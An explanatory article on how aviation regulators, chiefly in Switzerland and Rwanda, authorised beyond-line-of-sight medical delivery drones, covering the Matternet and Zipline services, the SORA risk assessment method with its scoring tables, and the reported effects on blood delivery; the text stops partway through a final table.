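# How regulators certified autonomous medical delivery drones that fly beyond line of sight

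## What regulators must approve before a medical drone flies out of sight

Medical delivery drones carry blood, laboratory samples and medicines between hospitals, laboratories and clinics. Since 2016, aviation and health authorities in several countries have let them fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where neither the pilot nor an observer can see the drone with their own eyes. In Rwanda, the American company Zipline flies blood to rural clinics. In Switzerland, another American company, Matternet, has carried samples between hospitals and laboratories for Swiss Post. The United States and Britain have also approved medical drone flights. No single certificate covers the whole service, although people often call these drones "certified". A company may need permission for its aircraft, itself, the particular flights and what it carries.

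### One delivery in Zurich

An accident report happens to contain a detailed account of how an ordinary flight worked. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB) wrote it after a Matternet drone came down in Lake Zurich in January 2019. According to the STSB's *Summarischer Bericht SUI-9909*, Swiss Post offered the service and bought the flights from Matternet. At the Klinik im Park, on the western shore of the lake, a Matternet employee took the packed sample and prepared the drone, a four-rotor machine with the model name M2. A conference call joined this employee to a colleague at the destination, the central laboratory across the lake, and to the flight director, who sat in a control room in Dübendorf outside the city. The crew had already flown a test flight that morning, as they did every day. They now worked through the checklists, and the flight director started the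 drone. (In the company's current product, according to Matternet's *our system*, software takes the customer's request and generates the route.)

The drone climbed straight up and then followed a programmed route of about 5.8 kilometres, flying 120 metres above the ground over built-up areas and 60 metres above the lake. The trip took seven or eight minutes. The employee at the far end looked after the landing spot and, if the automatic system failed, could land the drone by sight with a remote control. The drone then flew back, sometimes without a load. The STSB's *Final Report No. 2390* records that on another Zurich route, a drone delivered blood samples to a university campus on 9 May 2019 and started home empty.

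A loaded M2 weighed up to 13.2 kilograms and flew over houses for part of the way. Regulators call the danger to people below "ground risk" and the danger of collision with other aircraft "air risk". The route across the lake ran partly inside the control zones of Zurich airport and a military airfield, and its planners had to allow for a hospital helipad and a police helipad.

Measures that reduce the risk to people on the ground may do nothing to prevent a collision with another aircraft, and vice versa. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that the number of people living under a route is a good guide to how bad a crash would be but not to the chance of meeting another aircraft. Low-flying aircraft can be more common over thinly settled country than over a town.

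Patients also bear a risk that aviation law does not usually address. When the drone went into the lake in January 2019, the blood samples stayed intact, but the drone lay on the lake bed for three days. A sample that arrives three days late may be as useless as a broken one, and such a delay is even worse for a clinic waiting for blood to transfuse.

### What takes the place of the pilot's eyes

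International law has treated flight without a pilot as an exception since 1944, when Article 8 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation forbade it over a state's territory without that state's special authorisation. Many national rules later required the pilot of a small drone to watch it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, put this requirement in Part 107, its general rule for small drones. The FAA (2016) reasoned that every pilot has a duty to "see and avoid" other aircraft, and that a person on the ground cannot do this by looking out of the aircraft as a pilot on board does. It therefore required the remote pilot to be able to see the drone throughout the flight, with no aid beyond glasses or contact lenses. The pilot or an observer uses that view to track the drone's position, tilt, height and direction, watch for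 other air traffic, and make sure the drone does not endanger people or property.

Anyone who wants to fly a drone out of sight must find other ways to do what a pilot normally does by watching it. The FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Safety Explanation Guidelines and Guiding Questions* (2023) contains the questions an applicant must answer, and most of them are about these methods.

The most basic substitute is the command link, which the crew use to send orders and receive data. The FAA asks applicants how they will keep the drone within the link's capabilities and how they have tested this. In Zurich the link ran over the mobile phone network. The drone sent its flight data to the control room once a second, so the flight director could follow its position on a screen.

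A pilot's watch for other aircraft is harder to replace. Detect and avoid is the equipment and rules by which a drone notices other aircraft and keeps clear of them. The Zurich flight director saw nearby traffic on a feed that combined radar with signals from aircraft that broadcast their position, and the drone carried a collision-warning device of a type common in gliders. Aircraft that broadcast nothing are the weak point, so the FAA asks applicants how their system will raise an alert for them and at what distance. If a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second meets a drone head-on at 19, the Zurich cruising speed, they close at 79 metres per second, and a detection range of two miles leaves about 40 seconds to recognise the conflict and move. In the United States, drone makers and private pilots disagree about who should compensate for aircraft that do not broadcast. A proposed rule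 would in some circumstances require those aircraft to give way to drones. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

Engineers must also decide before take-off what the drone will do if its control link fails, and no answer is safe everywhere. The FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information* warns that a drone returning to its launch point may fly over people and create a hazard to other aircraft. Matternet instead had its drone continue along the programmed route to its destination.

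Losing track of its own position is more serious for a drone, because it can no longer keep to any route. After five seconds without a satellite signal, the M2's flight termination system, which automatically ends a flight in an emergency, released a parachute and stopped the motors. The drone was then supposed to sink at 3 to 5 metres per second while a siren warned people below.

### The aircraft, the operator, the operation and the cargo

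A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft's design, issued by the certification office of the national aviation authority. The office checks crewed aircraft designs against long-established standards. Small delivery drones had no such standards, and the FAA came to certify them through durability and reliability testing, in which the applicant must fly the whole aircraft many times without a failure. Many drones never go through type certification. Part 107 does not require an airworthiness certificate, and the Swiss service of 2019 did not rely on one. Engineers at the Swiss regulator, the Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA), instead assessed the M2's technical risks as part of authorizing the flights.

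An operator certificate approves the company that flies the aircraft, including its crew, manuals and maintenance. The aviation authority issues this too, usually through a separate office that inspects organisations rather than designs. American delivery companies get theirs under Part 135, the rules for small commercial carriers. Seven drone operators held one by 2025, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026). In 2019 Switzerland did not yet have an official licence for the crew of such a drone, so Matternet set its own standard, requiring flight directors to have a private pilot's licence, a degree in aviation or equivalent military training.

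Approval of the operation covers particular flights. It starts from a concept of operations, the applicant's description of where, how high, how fast, over whom and with what crew the drone will fly. If those flights would break a standing rule, the authority can grant a waiver or an exemption, either of which allows the operator to depart from a named rule under set conditions. Part 107 lists the rules that can be waived, including the line-of-sight rule, and the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* gives 90 days as the target for a decision. An exemption requires a separate petition.

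Either way, the permission comes with operating limits, which can cover wind, speed, height, route or the number of drones per pilot. In Zurich, the drone had to stay below 500 feet (about 150 metres) and out of cloud and icing conditions. FOCA granted permits of this kind for a year at most.

Medical cargo involves authorities outside aviation as well as the aviation regulator. The FAA asks waiver applicants how they secure the load and how they will protect people if it drops, and a separate part of the agency deals with hazardous materials. A health ministry, a medicines regulator or the receiving laboratory decides whether blood is fit for a patient after the flight. In Rwanda, the Ministry of Health worked directly with Zipline to fit the drones into the national blood supply.

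### What "autonomous" meant in the Swiss service

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes automatic drones from autonomous ones in *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020). An automatic drone flies routes that the operator has defined beforehand, and the remote pilot must be able to take control when something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone completes a safe flight without a pilot's intervention, using artificial intelligence to handle unforeseen events.

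The Zurich drones do not quite fit either description. They flew preset waypoints, which makes them automatic, yet nobody could steer them once they were out of sight. The flight director could give four orders:

- land: come down on the spot;
- hold: hover in place;
- resume: carry on with the mission;
- return: fly back to the starting point.

Software released the parachute, and the flight director could not. The STSB's January report lists six conditions for its release: the main battery failed, the drone tilted abnormally, it sank at an abnormal rate, it strayed more than 100 metres sideways from its route, it left its permitted height range, or it lost the satellite signal for more than five seconds. The drone was autonomous only in the sense that it carried out a plan and a set of emergency reactions that people had fixed in advance.

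Learned software gets its behaviour from training examples, such as many thousands of images of sky with and without a helicopter, rather than from conditions its developers write out for each action. An examiner can test each of the six parachute conditions in turn, but a camera system that has learned to recognise helicopters has no such list. The examiner instead has to ask how closely the training images resemble the sky over the actual route and how often the system misses a helicopter.

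The difference is one of degree, because written software can also surprise people. The drone that crashed in May 2019 released its parachute when two sets of calculations from its motion sensors diverged too far, a condition that is not among the six in the January report.

EASA bars autonomous drones from its "open" category, meant for low-risk flights that need no prior permission, because the system for that category cannot provide the level of verification they need. It allows them in the "specific" category, where the authority judges each operation on a risk assessment, and in the "certified" category, which is closer to crewed aviation.

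### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

A prescriptive rule specifies the means, such as fitting a certain part, holding a certain licence or keeping the drone in sight, while a performance-based rule specifies the result and lets the applicant choose the means. For example, a company could meet a requirement to detect other aircraft early enough to stay clear of them with a camera on the drone, radar on the ground or technology that doesn't exist yet. The American line-of-sight waiver moves an applicant from a prescriptive rule to a performance-based one. Under FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions*, the agency can waive the requirement for unaided sight when onboard detect and avoid or radar tracking gives the same awareness of the surroundings.

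Prescriptive rules are easy to check, and applicants know beforehand what will pass, but the rules work badly for machines they weren't written to cover. The World Economic Forum's *Advanced Drone Operations Toolkit* (2018), which openly advocates the performance-based approach, describes how FOCA evaluated drone parachutes. FOCA had no certification standard to apply, so it reviewed the parachute system at length and then tested it firsthand.

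When a rule specifies only a result, someone has to show that a given drone on a given route will achieve it. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated operation is acceptably safe under stated conditions. In Zurich, the safety case for a lost link might have started with the claim that losing the link does not endanger people below. The supporting argument would be that the drone flies on by itself over thinly populated ground, and that a parachute ends the flight if the drone strays from its route. The evidence would be flight logs, parachute tests and population maps, and the conditions would be limits on wind and weather. A regulator can challenge any part of this, for instance by asking what happens if the satellite signal fails at the same moment as the link.

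Such arguments are hard to compare, so many authorities use a common method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), to determine which safeguards an operation's ground and air risks require. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS, 2024), a group of national regulators, publishes the method. SORA gives each operation a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence. The European agency EASA accepted the current version as a means of compliance, a method for showing that a requirement is met, in its *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

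The performance-based approach has drawbacks. Janik Mischler of Swiss Post told the World Economic Forum that in the early years the conditions for flying over a city were "a moving target". The approach also depends heavily on the quality of the tests. FOCA had tested the parachute system itself, but in May 2019 the line joining an M2 to its parachute snapped on a sharp edge and the drone fell about 100 metres into a wood. An industry standard for drone parachutes, published in September 2018, already required that sharp edges not cut the lines.

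## Rwanda: approving a national blood delivery service from 2016

Rwanda approved a national drone service before it had any general rule that would have allowed one. President Paul Kagame opened the service on 14 October 2016 in Muhanga district, in the centre of the country. Gavi's *Rwanda launches world's first national drone delivery service powered by Zipline* (2016), an announcement from the international vaccine alliance that supported the project, describes a plan for up to 150 emergency blood deliveries a day to 21 hospitals and clinics that give transfusions in the western half of the country. Zipline based 15 drones at Muhanga, each able to carry 1.5 kilograms of blood on a 150-kilometre round trip.

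Blood is hard to keep in stock because it lasts 42 days at most, needs refrigeration and comes in many types, and a hospital cannot know which types it will need next week. Before the drones came, staff at Kabgayi District Hospital drove to the capital, Kigali, three times a week to collect blood, according to MIT Technology Review's *Zipline's Ambitious Medical Drone Delivery in Africa* (2017). The round trip took three to four hours, and emergencies required extra trips.

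To request a drone delivery, a laboratory technician ordered blood on a smartphone. Zipline's staff packed the blood into a cardboard box with a paper parachute and launched the drone, a 12-kilogram fixed-wing aircraft, from a catapult. The drone followed a programmed route that Zipline had drawn on a three-dimensional satellite map and then surveyed on the ground. An operator tracked the flight on a tablet and kept in touch with air traffic control in Kigali. The drone descended over the hospital, dropped the box into a target area five metres across and flew back without landing.

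The service grew more slowly than announced. By June 2017 Zipline was serving seven of the 21 sites, and an extension to the eastern half of the country, due early that year, was still being planned. Zipline had chosen Kabgayi as its first hospital because it was five kilometres from the base, close enough for a truck to bring the blood if the drones failed. The aviation regulator had not yet allowed night flights, so the hospital still relied on Kigali for blood after hours.

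### The exception in the 2016 rules

Rwanda issued its first drone regulations only five months before the launch. *Official Gazette nᵒ 20 of 16/05/2016* (2016) shows that the minister of state for transport signed them on 26 April 2016, although officials have since dated them to 2015. The Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority (RCAA) enforced them.

Rwanda's rules for ordinary drones were strict. A pilot had to keep the drone in sight without aids, fly only by day and fly only one drone at a time. The drone could not go higher than 300 feet or more than 300 metres from the pilot, and it had to stay 30 metres away from uninvolved people and buildings. It could not fly over towns. Even Kabgayi, five kilometres from Zipline's base, was nearly 17 times farther away than the 300-metre limit allowed.

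Zipline's service fitted within an exception that the regulations made for the state. They did not apply to "public unmanned aircraft", meaning drones that the government owned or chartered solely for its own use. A separate provision, Regulation 36, "strictly limited" autonomous aircraft to government functions, such as delivering emergency supplies. The regulations defined an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. This definition is looser than the European one, and Zipline's drones came close to meeting it because nobody could take direct control of them in the air.

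Under Regulation 36, each autonomous flight also needed authorisation from the chair of a national aviation security committee, for a set period and a particular area. The government body that ordered the flights was responsible for overseeing them, including the airworthiness of the drones. Read literally, this would have made the Ministry of Health, Zipline's customer, responsible for deciding whether Zipline's aircraft were fit to fly.

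In practice the RCAA did much of that work. According to the World Economic Forum, Rwanda authorised Zipline's drones as state aircraft for emergency deliveries only, and the RCAA had to approve every route and hospital. The service went through a long examination by the RCAA, but the general drone rules did not cover it. In that sense, The EastAfrican's *Rwanda skies now open for commercial drone flyers* (2018) was fair in describing it as "unregulated" until 2018.

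### Eighteen months from proposal to first flight

Public information about that examination comes largely from interviews that the World Economic Forum published in 2018 with Will Hetzler, Zipline's chief operating officer, and Andrew Mutabaruka, the RCAA's head of aviation safety. Both had reason to present the process favorably, and the Forum had by then helped to write the rules that replaced those of 2016.

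Zipline and the Ministry of Health began talking in early 2015. They spent about six months designing the project, and Zipline then worked with the RCAA for another year. A Drone Advisory Council brought in the ministries responsible for transport, infrastructure and agriculture, along with the president's office and the security services.

The RCAA started from the International Civil Aviation Organization's manual on remotely piloted aircraft and tried to make the flights as similar to crewed flights as possible. They still differed in control, because the pilot of a crewed aircraft can almost always take over from the automatic systems and Zipline's operator could not. Hetzler recalled that the RCAA cared less about continuous control than about how the drones would avoid collisions.

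Zipline therefore based its safety case on air risk and ground risk. It argued that so few aircraft used the airspace that the chance of a collision would be negligible even if the drones could not detect other aircraft and nobody kept the traffic apart. Zipline and air traffic control also set up a basic traffic-management system, which controllers used to separate the drones from other aircraft. The Forum estimated that waiting for a fully developed system would have taken two years or more.

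In spring 2016 Zipline supported its claims with video and flight data, and the RCAA inspected its sites and reviewed its training. The inspectors paid particular attention to the controller who supervises the flights and talks to air traffic control. Demonstrations in Rwanda followed. On a 10-kilometre route with observers posted along the way, the drone had to follow its planned track and hold its assigned altitude instead of rising and falling with the hills, because air traffic controllers can only separate aircraft whose height is predictable.

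Zipline also had to show that a delay would not spoil the blood. It demonstrated that a drone could circle for an hour and still deliver its cargo. This tested the link with the ministry's cold chain, the system that keeps blood refrigerated from donor to patient.

Hetzler gave far less detail about ground risk, the weaker side of the case. The sky over rural Rwanda was nearly empty, but the country is the most densely populated in mainland Africa. The aircraft's own safety features were the main protection for people under the routes. Karanja reports in *How To Navigate BVLOS Regulations in Africa*, an article for a drone trade publication, that Zipline's delivery drones have two motors, so that one can take over from the other, and a parachute for emergencies.

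### Performance-based rules for every drone

The state-aircraft exception suited one customer and one kind of flight, so a Rwandan company that wanted to survey a large farm beyond the pilot's sight could not get approval. In 2017 a task force of the RCAA, the ministry for information technology and the World Economic Forum met weekly to draft new regulations, known as Part 27, which the Cabinet approved in January 2018. This made Rwanda the first country to adopt performance-based regulation for all drones, according to CIO Africa's *Rwanda takes the lead in adopting performance-based drone regulation*.

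Mutabaruka outlined Part 27 to other aviation officials in Nairobi in *Rwanda's UAS Regulations* (2018). The risk depends on the type of drone and operation, and on the area. Operations are basic, specific or complex, and the RCAA draws on the SORA method to assess them.

An applicant for an operator certificate must send the RCAA a concept of operations and a risk assessment, as the Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Operator Certificate* explains. For flights beyond visual line of sight the demands become more specific. Karanja lists several:

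- The operator must demonstrate how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft, bad weather and obstacles.
- The drone must stay within direct radio range of its ground station unless the RCAA gives special approval, for which the operator has to prove that it can still control the drone safely.
- In controlled airspace, the operator must tell air traffic control about the drone's limits and its programmed emergency procedures, and controllers need a direct line to the remote pilot.
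- Flights over populated areas need emergency landing plans and further safeguards.

If the case falls short, the applicant can strengthen it. The World Economic Forum gives backup systems, extra training, proof of reliability and a second pilot as examples of what might be enough under performance-based rules.

The new rules relaxed some requirements. Operators could apply to fly at night, and the RCAA would consider each request individually. The rules also dropped the requirement for at least $1 million of liability insurance, which operators had been getting around, according to The EastAfrican. Penalties for flying without permission remained heavy. allAfrica's *Why Drone Use is Tightly Regulated* puts the prison term at three to five years.

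The reform at first slowed things down for Zipline. The company was about to expand from 21 sites to 473, and Hetzler expected the nearly 500 new SORA reviews, one for each route, to take five years. Rules that leave the choice of technology open can still create a lot of work if every route needs its own risk assessment. The expansion still went ahead. About six years after the launch, FreightWaves' *Rwanda launches nationwide drone delivery service with Zipline* reported that the company worked with more than 400 hospitals and clinics and carried three-quarters of the blood supplied outside Kigali. A new agreement opened the service to all government agencies, with a target of two million deliveries in Rwanda by 2029.

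### Delivery times, expired blood and deaths

In the most detailed study of the early service, published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2022, Nisingizwe and colleagues examined 12,733 blood orders that drones delivered to 20 health facilities between March 2017 and December 2019. The orders averaged about 12 a day, far below the 150 daily deliveries announced at the launch, although a large order may have needed more than one flight. Emergencies made up 43% of the orders.

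Drone deliveries took 49.6 minutes on average, including the time to prepare and pack the order, according to the systematic review *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*. This was 79 minutes faster than delivery by road based on the regional blood centre's estimates of driving time, and 98 minutes faster based on Google Maps. Nobody had timed the road journeys directly, so the comparison depends on the accuracy of those estimates. The time saved ranged from 3 to 211 minutes, depending on distance and road quality.

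The researchers measured waste with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. Using monthly records from 2015 onwards, they found that 7.1 fewer units of blood expired each month once drone deliveries had begun (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.8), which amounted to a 67% reduction after 12 months. Because the method compares facilities with their own past, other improvements in blood management at the time could account for part of the fall. Even if drone delivery caused the whole reduction, it is smaller than the World Economic Forum's *What the world can learn from Rwanda's approach to drones* suggests in its claim that the service had "nearly eliminated" wasted blood.

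Faster deliveries and fewer expired bags do not prove that more patients survive. *Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare*, by Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues, also examined health outcomes and concluded that not all hospitals saw an improvement. It advises governments to choose the number and location of drone bases so that blood arrives soon enough to matter for treatment. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda Is Using Drones to Improve Health Care* reports that the same study found a 40% fall in waste at the hospitals, and quotes Hummy Song, who co-wrote the study, on the mothers whose lives the service saved.

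The most striking reported figure is a 51% fall in hospital deaths from bleeding after childbirth. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services*, a research review, traces it to analyses done with the Rwandan Ministry of Health. The review treats the figure as awaiting independent confirmation because those analyses had appeared only outside peer-reviewed journals. The paper by Jeon and colleagues has now passed a journal's peer review, but one of its authors works for the ministry, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

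*Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa*, a scoping review, also found faster deliveries in Ghana, where several studies reported that delivery times fell from hours to less than 60 minutes, and in some cases less than 30. Others linked drone deliveries of vaccines to higher vaccination coverage and fewer missed vaccinations. According to the review, time savings matter only if they shorten the wait for treatment or test results, or keep supplies in stock.

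### How Ghana and other regulators responded

Ghana followed Rwanda most visibly in practice, by working with the same company on a large scale. The distribution bases in Ghana serve between 2,000 and 3,200 health facilities, depending on the study. FreightWaves described the drone rules of Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya as "lenient" compared with those of the United States.

That label does not fit Kenya well. Karanja describes the Kenyan regulator as strict, approving flights case by case based on pilot skills, airworthiness, insurance and the effects on people nearby. Zipline was one of the first companies allowed to fly beyond visual line of sight there, but Kenya has not yet allowed such flights on a large scale.

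An official of the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority told the World Economic Forum that it had used both Rwanda's framework and Kenya's work as models. The authority's *The Civil Aviation (Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems) Regulations, 2018* (2018) followed. In 2017 Zipline had agreements to make Tanzania its next country, but adopting similar rules did not bring the service there. Karanja's later list of African countries where the company has operated includes Rwanda, Ghana, Kenya, Ivory Coast and Nigeria, but not Tanzania.

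Nigeria sorts operations into low, medium and high risk, an approach similar to Rwanda's, and requires an operator certificate before considering flights beyond visual line of sight. Its cargo rules are more detailed than Rwanda's. The Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *Nigeria Civil Aviation Regulations Part 21* (2023) includes provisions on dangerous goods and on fire protection in the cargo compartment. South Africa began allowing flights beyond visual line of sight in 2015, before Rwanda did. Its approach is closer to traditional aviation, and it requires airworthiness certification for the drones that make these flights.

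Malawi began with a test site. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, wanted faster HIV tests for children and had studied drone flights between a hospital laboratory and a health centre in the capital, Lilongwe, which are 17 kilometres apart by road and 9.7 by air. In December 2016 it set up a drone corridor with the Malawian regulator. Operators start every operation in the corridor with a call to air traffic control, and those who prove themselves there can seek permission to fly elsewhere in the country.

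Africa still has no common system, so a company has to apply separately in each country. Karanja notes that some regulators copy rules from other regions that are hard to apply locally.

### Was Rwanda a test site?

In its article on lessons from Rwanda, the Forum promised drone makers quicker access to airspace than they could get in the United States or Europe, and described the country as "a sandbox to test their ideas". The people living under the flight paths did not choose to be part of a test, and it is hard to know what they thought of it. The Forum reports that Zipline and the government won over local communities, partly by showing that the drones were not filming them. MIT Technology Review, however, called Rwanda a highly authoritarian state where few people dare to criticise government programmes in public, and found that many were sceptical in private. These sceptics asked why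 the government was paying for unproven technology when the country was short of ambulances and health workers.

The government pays Zipline a fixed amount per delivery and guarantees a minimum volume, but neither side would disclose the terms, so outsiders can't work out how many ambulances the same money would have bought. Hetzler admitted in 2017 that routine restocking cost more by drone than by road, but claimed savings in emergencies.

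Rwandan hospitals did need faster blood deliveries. MIT Technology Review cited a World Health Organization estimate of one maternal death for every 344 live births in Rwanda, 20 times the American rate. Bleeding caused about a quarter of those deaths. At Muhororo District Hospital, the second to receive deliveries, one trip for blood along dirt roads and past landslides could take a whole day. Zipline was partly meeting this need and partly using a poor country's airspace to perfect a product for richer customers. It already planned to bring its service to the United States, where it later needed waivers and exemptions to fly out of sight.

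According to Mutabaruka, the RCAA had its own reasons for regulating drones. Cheap drones were reaching the market, and it feared finding them in its airspace with no rules in place, as had happened in other countries. The government also wanted to improve care in remote hospitals. The RCAA registered the drones already in Rwanda, borrowed from European rules and consulted other airspace users. None of that required Zipline, and the RCAA held the company back in some respects, notably over night flights and the approval of individual routes.

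The charge that regulator and company were too close is harder to dismiss. Hetzler said that Zipline prefers to have a local institution argue its case, and in Rwanda that institution was the health ministry, backed by the president's office. The RCAA would have found it very difficult to refuse. The RCAA and Zipline also developed working procedures together, and Zipline's head of regulatory affairs for Africa later praised the partnership in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, for sharing data and moving through test phases. The same article's explanation of why Rwanda wrote its drone rules repeats almost exactly what Mutabaruka had told the World Economic Forum, without attributing the words to him.

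## Switzerland: the risk assessment behind flights between hospitals

Switzerland contributed a good deal to the SORA method that Rwanda drew on for its 2018 rules. Until late 2022, Lorenzo Murzilli of FOCA, the Swiss regulator, led the JARUS working group that developed it. While the group was still writing the method, FOCA was deciding whether drones could carry laboratory samples over Swiss cities.

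The flights began in mid-March 2017 between two hospitals in Lugano that had until then exchanged samples by road. Swiss Post ran the project with Matternet and the hospital group EOC. Swiss Post (2017) reported about 70 test flights in the first weeks. It also announced that FOCA had given its approval after inspecting the drone and its safety components and setting the legal conditions for flying it.

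The drone cruised at 36 kilometres an hour that spring. By October it flew twice as fast and carried a collision-warning device, which the partners had added after the first tests. Swiss Post announced in *Further drone flights in Lugano* (2017) that the October flights would be the first to carry real samples and urgently needed medicine, in a box that met the transport rules for biological substances. By April 2019 the service had made more than 3,000 flights in Lugano, Bern and Zurich, according to Swissinfo (2019).

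FOCA later wrote that it had based its original approval on version 1.0 of SORA. Its letter appears in *Sicherheitsempfehlung Nr. 587* (2023) from the accident investigation board (STSB, or SUST in German). But JARUS published version 1.0 on 26 June 2017, about three months after the Lugano approval. Either FOCA used a draft that JARUS circulated in 2016, or the letter refers to a later permit. Both readings fit Swiss Post's complaint that the conditions kept changing.

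### From a planned flight to a safety level

SORA takes its targets from the safety record of crewed aviation. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which contains the current European text of SORA, sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The target for mid-air collisions is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in airspace where pilots mostly keep their own distance from other aircraft, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

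No drone company can show such rates by flying, since a million hours is 114 years of continuous flying. SORA instead estimates how much harm a crash would do and uses that to limit how often the operator may lose control of the drone. An unplanned parachute landing counts as a loss of control, even if the drone comes down inside its planned area.

The method has ten steps. In the first, the applicant writes the concept of operations and draws the flight on a map. A margin around the normal route gives the crew room to bring the drone back or land it safely. A ground buffer surrounds this margin and is wide enough to contain a drone that falls after leaving it. Under the simplest rule, the buffer's width equals the drone's height above the ground.

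SORA does not cover privacy, insurance or collisions between two drones. It also excludes cargo that is dangerous in itself, and EASA gives hazardous medical samples as an example. A hospital service may therefore need a separate assessment of its cargo.

The second step scores the ground risk from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. The scores for the three smallest sizes of drone are:

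| Highest population density (people per km²) | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground closed to outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

Each point stands for roughly ten times as much expected harm. EASA assumes that a crashing drone endangers 6.5 square metres of ground if it measures up to 1 metre, 65 square metres if up to 3 metres, and 650 square metres if up to 8 metres. It also assumes that the crash would kill almost anyone inside that area.

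The most densely populated area under a route determines the risk score for the whole route. For flights below 500 feet, EASA suggests a population map with squares of 200 by 200 metres. A single square with more than 200 people therefore puts the whole route in at least the band of 5,000 to 50,000 people per square kilometre.

In the third step the applicant can subtract points for measures that reduce the harm:

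- Sheltering earns one point, because people spend at most about 10% of their time outdoors and a drone under 25 kilograms should not break through a roof. It earns two if the operator also flies only when even more people are indoors.
- Restricting flights to times and places with fewer people earns one or two points.
- Watching the ground during the flight and steering around people earns one.
- Softening the impact, usually with a parachute, earns one point if it cuts the risk by 90% and two if it cuts it by 99%.

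A drone that still scores above 7 leaves SORA for the "certified" category.

Air risk has four classes, from class a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to class d, where they are common. The operator finds the class with a decision tree based on height, air traffic control, nearby airports or heliports, and whether the ground below is urban. A flight below 500 feet is in class b over countryside in uncontrolled airspace and class c over a city. FOCA's *Determination of the Initial Air Risk Class (ARC)* (2023) lists Zurich among the urban areas, where the regulator expects more low-flying helicopters. The operator can argue for a lower class by limiting when and where the drone flies.

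The remaining air risk class determines how well the drone must be able to detect and avoid other aircraft. Class a has no such requirement. In class b, the drone may only need to drop quickly to a height where no crewed aircraft flies. In class d, its detect and avoid system must meet the same standards as other new technology in crewed aviation.

The seventh step combines the two scores into the SAIL:

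| Air risk | Final ground risk 2 or less | Ground 3 | Ground 4 | Ground 5 | Ground 6 | Ground 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Class b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Class c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| Class d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

At SAIL IV, the operator should lose control less than once in 10,000 flight hours.

The eighth step, containment, deals with a drone that flies away. The applicant works out how far the drone could travel in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35, and finds the average population density in that ring. Crowds within one kilometre of the flight area count separately. The more people there are, the stronger the system must be that keeps the drone inside the flight area.

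The SAIL then determines whether the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives with low, medium or high robustness. The objectives cover areas such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link, bad weather and human error. Robustness is the lower of two ratings, one for how well a measure works and one for how well the applicant has proved it, so a very good maintenance programme with poor proof scores low.

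At the low level, the applicant only has to declare that it meets the objective. At the medium level, it normally has to supply evidence, and at the high level, the authority or a body the authority appoints checks the claim. In the tenth step, the applicant gathers all of this into one portfolio, the safety case.

The SAIL also determines who examines the drone's design. Up to SAIL III, the national authority may accept a statement from the designer. SAIL IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and SAIL V and VI require a type certificate.

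### What version 2.5 changed

JARUS published version 2.0 of SORA in January 2019 and version 2.5 in May 2024. Since 1 April 2026, the Swiss regulator has refused new applications that use version 2.0, according to FOCA's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA)*.

The largest change concerns ground risk. Under version 2.0, applicants decided whether the area was populated or sparsely populated and estimated the energy of a typical crash. For that estimate, Traficom, the Finnish regulator, tells applicants in its *SORA risk assessment* guidance to use cruise speed for fixed-wing drones and free-fall speed for those with rotors. In version 2.5, JARUS replaced this method with the density bands and the drone's top speed. It also removed flying within sight from the starting score, and applicants now claim credit for it instead.

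Operators no longer get any credit for an emergency response plan. Such a plan helps them call an ambulance or put out a fire after a crash, but it does not make the drone less likely to hit somebody.

JARUS also rewrote the containment step and placed it before the safety objectives. EASA (2023) described the draft as fully compatible with version 2.0 except on containment, where the requirement was lower.

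### The Matternet M2 over Zurich

The M2 is an example of how the tables work. It weighs up to 13.2 kilograms loaded and measures 80 centimetres across the frame, or about 1.3 metres with the propellers. In early 2019 it flew at up to 20 metres per second. Version 2.5 did not exist then, so the example below uses today's tables and does not reproduce FOCA's own calculation.

The M2 is slow enough for the 1-metre column but too wide, so it belongs in the 3-metre column. EASA describes the band below 50,000 as including the downtown area of most cities, which fits central Zurich. This column and band give a starting score of 7.

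Most people in a city are indoors and the drone weighs less than 25 kilograms, so sheltering lowers the risk score by one point. A parachute with full credit lowers it by two more, to 4.

Air risk over a city starts in class c, which combines with a ground score of 4 to give SAIL IV. If the operator persuades FOCA that the route belongs in class b, the result is SAIL III. The class could rise to d near a hospital helipad in controlled airspace, and the flight would then need SAIL VI even if the parachute lowered its ground score.

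The parachute's credit changes the result as follows:

| Parachute credit | Final ground risk | SAIL in air class b | SAIL in air class c |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (2 points) | 4 | III | IV |
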